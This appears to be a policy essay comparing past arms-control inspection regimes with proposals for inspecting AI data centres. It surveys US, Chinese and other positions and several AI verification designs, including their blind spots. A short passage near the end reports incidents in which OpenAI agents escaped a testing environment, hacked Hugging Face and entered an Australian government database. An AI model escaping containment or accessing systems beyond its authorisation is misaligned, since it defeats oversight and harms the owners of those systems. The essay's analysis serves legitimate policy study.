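The defence argument was more substantial than outsiders knew. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs, to study the threat. Officials maintained that this was lawful defensive work. Inspectors might have disagreed, and the United States would have been suspicious of a rival that had done the same.

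The draft protocol would have applied equally to all parties and allowed hosts to protect secrets. The United States rejected it after helping to negotiate it for more than six years. Equal treatment and protection for secrets are evidently not enough to persuade a government that thinks inspections would reveal little about others and something important about itself.

### Missile inspections between rivals

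Moscow refused inspectors for most of the Cold War. In 1948 its UN representative, Jacob Malik, said it would be "folly" to disclose everything and then watch others invent pretexts for dropping disarmament. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. The Arms Control Association, which recounts both episodes, adds that Washington sometimes proposed inspections mainly to embarrass the Soviets. When the superpowers limited their missiles in the 1970s, they counted them by satellite instead of sending inspectors.

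Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy on inspection. In Prague in April 1987 he called for inspection of military bases, factories and test ranges, and Soviet negotiators soon proposed kinds of inspection that the United States would not accept. American officials had demanded intrusive inspection for decades without having to consider seriously what it would mean at their own bases.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed that December, eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked each side's list of missiles and sites and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories. At Votkinsk, in Russia, Americans X-rayed missile canisters leaving the plant to make sure they didn't contain banned missiles. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant near Salt Lake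 City.

Over thirteen years the parties carried out 851 inspections. Americans carried out about 60 per cent of them, at 130 sites in Russia and three other former Soviet republics. The other side carried out the rest, at 31 sites in the United States and five Western European countries. Both sides worked under the same rules, but the numbers differ because the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy and more places to check. The last inspections took place in 2001, a decade after the last missile was destroyed.

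The treaty itself lasted until 2019. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then the inspection rights had expired, and they had never covered undeclared sites. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers what it said was the missile's canister. The United States declined to attend because a static display could not establish the missile's range, and it withdrew from the treaty that August.

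New START, in force from February 2011, covered the long-range nuclear missiles and bombers of the United States and Russia. Each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year. The visiting team chose a base from an agreed list at short notice, then picked a missile there. The host opened the missile's front section so that the inspectors could count the warheads, but could keep them covered to hide their design. Neither government could turn a team away merely by citing national security. Both countries thus gave a rival's inspectors closer access to their nuclear missiles than either has given the IAEA or the OPCW.

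By the American count, the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections under New START when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia said it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection because sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington disputed this, and in January 2023 it declared Russia in breach of the treaty. On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bases with drones and now wanted to inspect them. Iran later made much the same objection. A state can fear that inspections will help an attacker even if it considers the agreement fair.

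Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons without the inspections. The United States responded by withholding data of its own. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but the department could no longer be sure. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. It expired in February 2026 "with nothing to replace it" (Iran Daily), leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

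China has never accepted inspections of this kind with the United States. When the United States invited it to join arms talks in 2020, a Chinese official said China would gladly take part once the United States had reduced its arsenal to China's level. But in a 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, China accepted limits on forces within 100 kilometres of their common borders and mutual inspections of those forces. The agreement covered conventional troops, and relations between the governments were improving, so it shows only that China has no fixed objection to foreign officers visiting its army units.

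### India's list of civilian plants

India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and staying out hurt its nuclear power industry. After its first nuclear test, in 1974, most suppliers gradually stopped selling it nuclear fuel and reactors. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium.

In a bargain with the United States announced in 2005, India agreed to divide its nuclear programme into civilian and military parts and put the civilian part under IAEA safeguards. India itself decided which reactors to classify as civilian, and chose 14 of the 22 then operating or under construction. In August 2008 the IAEA's Board approved the safeguards agreement, and in September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporting countries, waived its usual demand for full safeguards. Opposition in India was strong enough to force a vote of confidence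 in parliament, which the government narrowly won. Left-wing critics argued that the deal would tie Indian policy to Washington.

India has since put plants under safeguards much as it promised. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, eleven power reactors, three fuel plants and two storage facilities in India are under safeguards, more than in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states combined. Unlike those states, India cannot freely withdraw its listed reactors from safeguards, although the agreement mentions unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, resembles China's and Russia's and gives inspectors no extra access.

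India, a founding member of the Non-Aligned Movement, accepted permanent inspection of its power stations while remaining outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it still calls unfair. In return it received uranium, technology and terms close to those given to nuclear-weapon states, which partly met its complaint about unequal treatment. It is impossible to tell whether the supplies or the terms mattered more, but India's fuel shortage better explains the timing, because the complaint was already forty years old.

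### Terms that went with acceptance

| Agreement | Inspected on equal terms | Who chose the sites | Host's right to refuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safeguards offer and protocol | No | IAEA, mainly from an American list | Yes, on security grounds | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All members | OPCW, or any accusing member | Only in American law | In force; no challenge inspection |
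| Draft biological protocol | All parties | Inspectors, or an accusing party | Could limit access | Rejected by the United States, 2001 |
| 1987 missile treaty | The rival | The rival, from an agreed list | No | Inspections ended 2001; US withdrew 2019 |
| New START | The rival | The rival, from an agreed list | No | Inspections stopped 2020; expired 2026 |
| India's safeguards | No | IAEA, from an Indian list | Not at listed plants | In force |

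Almost all the inspections that took place were limited to listed sites. A government that knows in advance where inspectors may go can move its secrets elsewhere. Of the agreements discussed here that are in force, only the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member that accuses another of a violation send inspectors to any site, and no member has ever used that power.

The United States cared most about having a right to refuse inspections when the inspectors answered to an international body. Each superpower gave up that right to the other, which is surprising if refusal is about protecting secrets, since the other superpower was the most likely to exploit them. Reciprocity may explain why. A country that turned away the other's inspectors could expect to lose its own visits, which revealed something it badly wanted to know. The United States got no comparable benefit from admitting the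 IAEA to a store of American plutonium. The threat of losing visits is also the kind of mutual punishment that Downs and colleagues thought deep agreements needed, and the two governments could carry it out without asking anyone else.

The same arrangement made the inspections easy to end. Russia had no other reason to stay once it no longer thought its visits to American bases were worth the risk of admitting Americans to its own. Both missile treaties also let a party leave if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger, with six months' notice under the first and three under the second. The United States and Russia both walked away even though they had negotiated every clause and had kept to the inspection rules for years.

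The agreements still in force have required less of these governments. Inspections of one American storage site or two Chinese plants place little burden on either country, and neither would gain much by leaving. Destroying chemical weapons stockpiles was a far larger commitment, and Russia and the United States both completed it, but their armed forces had largely stopped wanting these weapons.

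## What authority over AI the main developing states say they would accept

No international inspector is publicly known to have asked to enter a data centre where a company trains advanced AI, so the governments that would have to agree have no record of accepting or refusing. They have stated positions, many of which they gave in the Security Council during 2026. These statements are weaker evidence than conduct, because a government may accept in negotiations what it rejects in a speech. But American and Chinese officials have been fairly clear about whose authority they would refuse.

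### The United States

At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration has used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general since September, though researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. Trump also said the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it", but he did not suggest that foreigners should help watch it.

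Two months earlier Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that international discussion must not drift towards global governance. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports his reasoning that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He was arguing from sovereign equality, as Iraq did in 1991. But the United States could already veto any inspections the Council tried to impose on it, so his statement matters most for proposals to create an AI agency by treaty, which it also seems to rule out.

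He had already taken this position at the Council in September 2025, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He said much the same at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). There he also urged governments to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by building their national systems on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the plan, international bodies favour burdensome rules and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather spread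 American standards by exporting the technology that uses them.

The United States has opposed even UN bodies with no power over anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel of forty experts to summarise research on AI. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

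The Trump administration apparently does not object to verification itself. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. However, this system would not let anyone inspect AI, and the United States had rejected inspectors for the same treaty in 2001.

The Trump administration has relied on promises from companies at home. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The administration has not made outside audits compulsory under American law, so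 it is unlikely to accept compulsory audits by an international body soon.

### China

China asks for more international authority over AI than the United States does, but says little about what that authority could do inside China. On 24 November 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing new technology. He also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

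The sovereignty Fu was defending is mostly a right to buy and build technology. At the Council's September meeting, Xinhua reported, Fu said that every country may choose its own AI products, and he condemned exclusive groups that force others to take sides. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* takes this as a reference to the United States, which restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Nobody had proposed sending inspectors, so Fu was not objecting to them. He said that technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, though he did not say that foreigners should provide that oversight.

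Fu wanted a global framework that commands broad consensus. China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai in July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The agreement commits the organisation to "extensive consultation" and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary mentions no power to inspect.

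Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes China's original proposal for the organization, under which each member could develop AI in line with its own circumstances. China described the organization as a supplement to the UN. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the same conference in July 2025, called for countries to share safety testing and information about threats. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said all countries have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and supported UN discussion of an international institution to govern it. Neither the plan nor the initiative proposes admitting foreign inspectors.

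China would probably accept a body that it had helped to design and that could not overrule it. Such a regime would be agreed, but shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it would require little change in China's conduct. Supporting the UN also carries little risk for China, since it can veto any Security Council order against itself. Similarly, China is a full member of the IAEA, but its protocol with the agency gives inspectors no extra access.

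### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have been more flexible with each other than in public debate. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

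It is unclear whether that meeting took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, and he described the incident channel as still being set up. He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, in talks that were supposed to advance the dialogue, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. By late November neither government appeared to have announced a separate formal session, so they met the deadline only if the leaders' talks count.

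The Shenzhen meeting produced a limited understanding. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control. Either side would find it nearly impossible to check whether the other was keeping an unwritten promise about what happens inside a military headquarters.

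Exchanging testing methods requires no access to anyone's computers, but it could give officials a shared idea of what an inspection should look for. Moving from there to actual inspections could take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty letting in each other's missile inspectors until 24 years later. The United States and China are also still competing hard. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely.

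### France, Britain, India and the Gulf states

Of the permanent members, France has argued most directly that the Security Council should deal with dangerous AI. It used its presidency to hold the September 2026 meeting, the first the Council had devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. France had also backed a joint statement on AI and security that Slovenia initiated in December 2025 (the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). These positions support discussing AI in the Council, which is much less than proposing that the Council send inspectors.

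Britain held the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The British government said the text did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address national security. Its AI Security Institute tests American companies' models before release, with the companies' agreement. Britain has thus accepted that useful checks on foreign developers can rest on consent, though in this arrangement it has the advantage of doing the inspecting.

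India has said little about AI inspection or the Council's part in it. Its national guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary commitments. At the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi listed national sovereignty among his principles for AI, but he chiefly meant a country's right to its own data. India objected in 2004 when the Council made general law on weapons, so it would probably resist if the Council tried to make law on AI without India's participation.

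The Gulf states' chip purchases are better evidence of what they would accept than their statements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, which the Saudi state owns, to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted a foreign government's oversight because they wanted the chips, much as India accepted safeguards when it needed uranium. These checks need neither a treaty nor the Council, and the United States can impose them on customers while rejecting a global regulator for itself.

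### What companies have offered

The companies that build the most advanced models have offered outsiders more access than any government has. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators working alongside a company's staff could see training decisions as they happen instead of relying, as visiting inspectors do, on the evidence left afterwards.

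These offers show what firms may tolerate, and they weaken the claim that close outside scrutiny would ruin a company. They are weaker evidence about states, because a company can choose its evaluators, write the contract and perhaps end it. A company also fears Chinese intelligence officers as much as its government does, and it cannot promise access that Washington forbids. The heads of both companies addressed the Council on the same day as Kratsios and urged international cooperation to manage the risks (Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)). Their government told the Council there was no reason to constrain the technology with new global structures.

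### What verification proposals assume about consent

Researchers have nevertheless begun to design inspections for AI. Most start from the specialised chips that large models need, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Some designs have the host keep a tamper-evident record of the work its chips do. Inspectors then pick parts of the record at random and repeat those calculations on a computer that both sides trust. If one per cent of the records were false, and repeating a calculation always exposed a false one, the chance of catching the host with n checks would be

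$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

With 300 checks, the assurance is about 95 per cent. Inspectors could get it without seeing most of what the company did, which eases the transparency–security trade-off that defeated inspections in Iraq. But the method covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so it would miss a secret cluster, as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared enrichment plant.

Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and trust between states, and still found promising ways to check compliance. In their view, being able to verify an agreement can make it politically possible. That view assumes governments want a deal but fear being cheated, which does not yet describe Washington's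 public position.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study that describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attack. The host must agree to nearly all of these checks, since it has to allow the devices to be installed and staff to talk. Whistleblowers are the main exception, because they can report what their government would prefer to hide.

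*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) would delegate more power. It recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of any AI development above a set amount of computing and could pause work it considered too dangerous. By joining, a state would consent in advance to decisions it might later oppose. Iran accepted a similar arrangement for disputed sites in its 2015 deal, but Kratsios has rejected this kind of authority for the United States.

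*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and would monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Members would register every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips fit in two ordinary AI servers, so inspectors would have far more possible sites to check than the IAEA does.

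Under the draft treaty, the two leading powers would join by consent, while other states would come under pressure. Members could deny chips to states that stay outside and respond to dangerous projects with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and the destruction of hardware. A small state that joined to avoid these measures would be accepting under pressure, as Syria did in 2013. Members would have to convince such states that the threats will stop once they comply, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

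In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, first with cyberattacks and ultimately by striking data centres. This would require no formal agreement, but a government would have to know what its rivals were building. If it relied on spies and guessed wrong, it might attack a harmless data centre, so even this approach gives rivals some reason to let each other inspect their AI projects.

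| Proposal | Who would check | Whose consent it needs | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Rival states or a body they trust | The parties | Depends on the agreement |
| Baker and colleagues | The parties, using devices and people | The parties and, in practice, operators | Depends on the agreement |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of national institutes | Members, given once in advance | Incentives to join |
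| Scher and colleagues | A technical body of the coalition | The United States and China above all | Denial of chips, sanctions, possibly force |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly national intelligence services | Nobody's | The threat of sabotage applies to all |

### A request to inspect a data centre

Suppose governments have agreed to limit the size of training runs and suspect a company of secretly exceeding the limit at a large data centre. Inspectors want to count the chips, read the power records and repeat a sample of the calculations. The site could be in Texas, or it could be in the United Arab Emirates, where American and Emirati companies are building a very large campus.

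| Legal basis and site | Who is bound | Who may refuse | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council order, Texas | Nobody, unless the United States lets the order pass | The United States, by veto | A debate in the General Assembly and some embarrassment |
| Council order, Emirates | The Emirates and every other UN member | The Emirates have no lawful refusal, but any permanent member can veto the order | Sanctions or worse, if no permanent member blocks them |
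| Treaty agency, Texas | The United States, on the terms the Senate approved | The President, if Congress reserves that right | A finding of breach, and other members may stop complying |
| Treaty agency, Emirates | The Emirates, if they joined | Nobody, apart from exceptions in the treaty | A finding of breach, referral to the Council, perhaps lost chip supplies |
| US–China deal, Texas | The United States and China | In practice the United States, by breaking the deal | Its own visits to Chinese data centres |
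| US–China deal, Emirates | Only the United States and China, unless the Emirates sign too | The Emirates | American chips and goodwill |

The Council's formal authority is strongest over a data centre in the Emirates, and it has none over one in Texas. Even in the Emirates, any of the five permanent members could block an inspection order. Washington might veto it if the data centre served an American company, and Beijing might if it served a Chinese one. Syria's experience shows that another state's veto can protect a state that has none. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it, which embarrasses the state that cast it but does not give inspectors access.

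A treaty agency would put both states under the same written rules, but the United States would probably weaken them for itself. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and Congress could let the President refuse inspections on security grounds, as it did for chemical weapons. Inspectors could then insist on entering the Emirati site but not the Texan one. The Emirates could fairly object, though they might join anyway if membership brought a secure supply of chips.

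The bilateral deal has the most force in Texas, because the United States would lose something it wants if it refused. The superpowers obeyed the inspection rules of their missile treaties for years for the same reason. The deal binds nobody in the Emirates, because a treaty between two states cannot create duties for a third without its consent. The same problem arose under the 1987 missile treaty with American missiles based in Europe, and Washington signed separate agreements with the host countries. It could do so again, and also make access for inspectors a condition of its export licences. But the Emirates would gain no right to carry out inspections of their own in return.

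The host state's consent may not be enough to inspect a data centre, which was rarely a problem with weapons plants. The Emirates could let inspectors into the building and still be unable to show them what the chips had been doing, because the company that rented them may hold the records and passwords in another country. Inspectors would then also need the consent of the company and probably of its home government. Delay also helps a cheat more than it does with nuclear material, because uranium leaves traces for years, whereas someone can delete a training record or copy a finished model abroad within hours. An inspector who arrives after the 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows might find only idle machines. Any of the three arrangements would therefore work better with monitoring devices already in place, but the Council could order these in advance only by treating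 the whole industry as a threat to peace.

### The case for ordering inspections

Defenders of imposed authority can argue that it is faster than negotiation. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to act against terrorist financing. AI systems improve greatly within a year, so a treaty that took ten years to write might regulate systems no longer in use.

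A Council order also applies to states that will not join a treaty. If most governments limited dangerous development, a company could move to a country outside the treaty, and that country would profit from everyone else's restraint. Guzman's complaint that requiring consent lets a few states block the rest has some force here. Under the MIRI draft, member states would respond with threats. A Council order would at least give such pressure a legal basis and a procedure, and fifteen governments, rather than two, could amend it.

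The hardest case to answer is an emergency that frightens all five permanent members. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council's September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation recounts both incidents. Australia could complain to Washington but had no right to inspect the company. If a more capable system spread through data centres in many countries, the major powers might want the same thing, and there would be no time to draft a treaty. The Council could order every state, including its permanent members, to preserve records and admit technical teams within a day.

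Such an order would be lawful, and applying it equally would answer part of Iraq's complaint about selective treatment. It might win wide support, since non-aligned governments accepted the Council's authority over Iraq when they thought the situation exceptional. But the permanent members would have consented to it. The emergency argument therefore supports using the Council when the great powers already agree, but not against a great power that is itself the source of the danger. Most of the leading developers now work in the United States and China, both of which are permanent members.

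The argument that the Security Council could compel holdouts has the same weakness. The Council could impose inspections on a small state that attracted a reckless company, provided that no permanent member protected that state, but not on the United States or China, which hold vetoes and are where evasion would matter most. If the inspectors visited data centres in the Gulf but not those in Texas and Guizhou, the Gulf states would also have a stronger complaint than Iraq had, because unlike Iraq they would not have attacked anyone.

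The Council can vote for an inspection in an afternoon, but it has no staff with the expertise to inspect a data centre. For Iraq it could borrow weapons experts from governments and the IAEA. It has set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), but that group only advises. A useful emergency order would need trained inspectors, agreed methods and devices that operators had already installed. Governments would have to agree to put these in place beforehand, and the same agreement could set the conditions under which the Council may send inspectors without the host's consent.
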